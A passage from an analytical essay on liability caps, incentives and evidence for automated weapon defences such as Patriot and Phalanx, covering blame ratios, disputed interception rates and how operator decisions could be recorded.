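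The act can also push a seller in the opposite direction, because it covers only claims connected with an act of terrorism. The cap applies if the system misses a terrorist's drone, but probably not if it shoots at a news helicopter on a day when nobody is attacking. Suppose the cap reduces what the seller pays for each death in an attack to a third of the full damages. A death from a false alarm when there is no attack then costs the seller three times as much, which amounts to a blame ratio of 3 and gives it a reason to make the system slow to fire. The same cap can therefore make a seller careless about mistaken shots during an attack and too cautious the rest of the time.

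### Losses that nobody can observe

Nearly all of these proposals depend on an estimate of what would have happened under the other policy, which nobody can observe. A supporter of automatic fire can claim that delay killed six sailors, and an opponent can reply that any competent operator would have stopped the missile in time.

Even a defence's actual results can be hard to establish. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot had succeeded in about 80% of its engagements with Iraqi missiles over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel, but later lowered these figures to 70% and 40%. In 1992 Congress's General Accounting Office found that only about 9% of engagements were supported by the strongest kind of evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead. The office did not conclude that the other engagements had failed, because the Army had not collected the data needed to tell.

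Exaggeration matters most in close decisions. With a stated exchange rate of 1.5, an opponent in case A can get the defence rejected by cutting the estimate of prevented deaths by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5. To get the defence approved in case B, a supporter would have to more than triple the estimate, from 3 to over 9, and other officials are more likely to notice a change that large.

Phalanx already recommends when to fire in manual mode, so a navy could collect better evidence by recording every recommendation and the operator's response. If the operator refuses to fire and the contact turns out to be a friendly helicopter, automatic fire would have been a mistake. If he agrees, the record shows how many seconds he took. Records from automatic mode are less useful because they contain no operator decisions for comparison. Someone still has to judge, usually with a simulation, whether the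 operator's delay would have led to deaths, and either side can choose assumptions that favour its case.

The two sides could agree on the simulation before any attack. They could also make predictions that others can check, such as how many false alarms the gun will produce in the next six months. A minister could then give more weight to whoever predicts well. But an engineer who is right about false alarms may still be wrong about how many sailors a slower crew would have lost.
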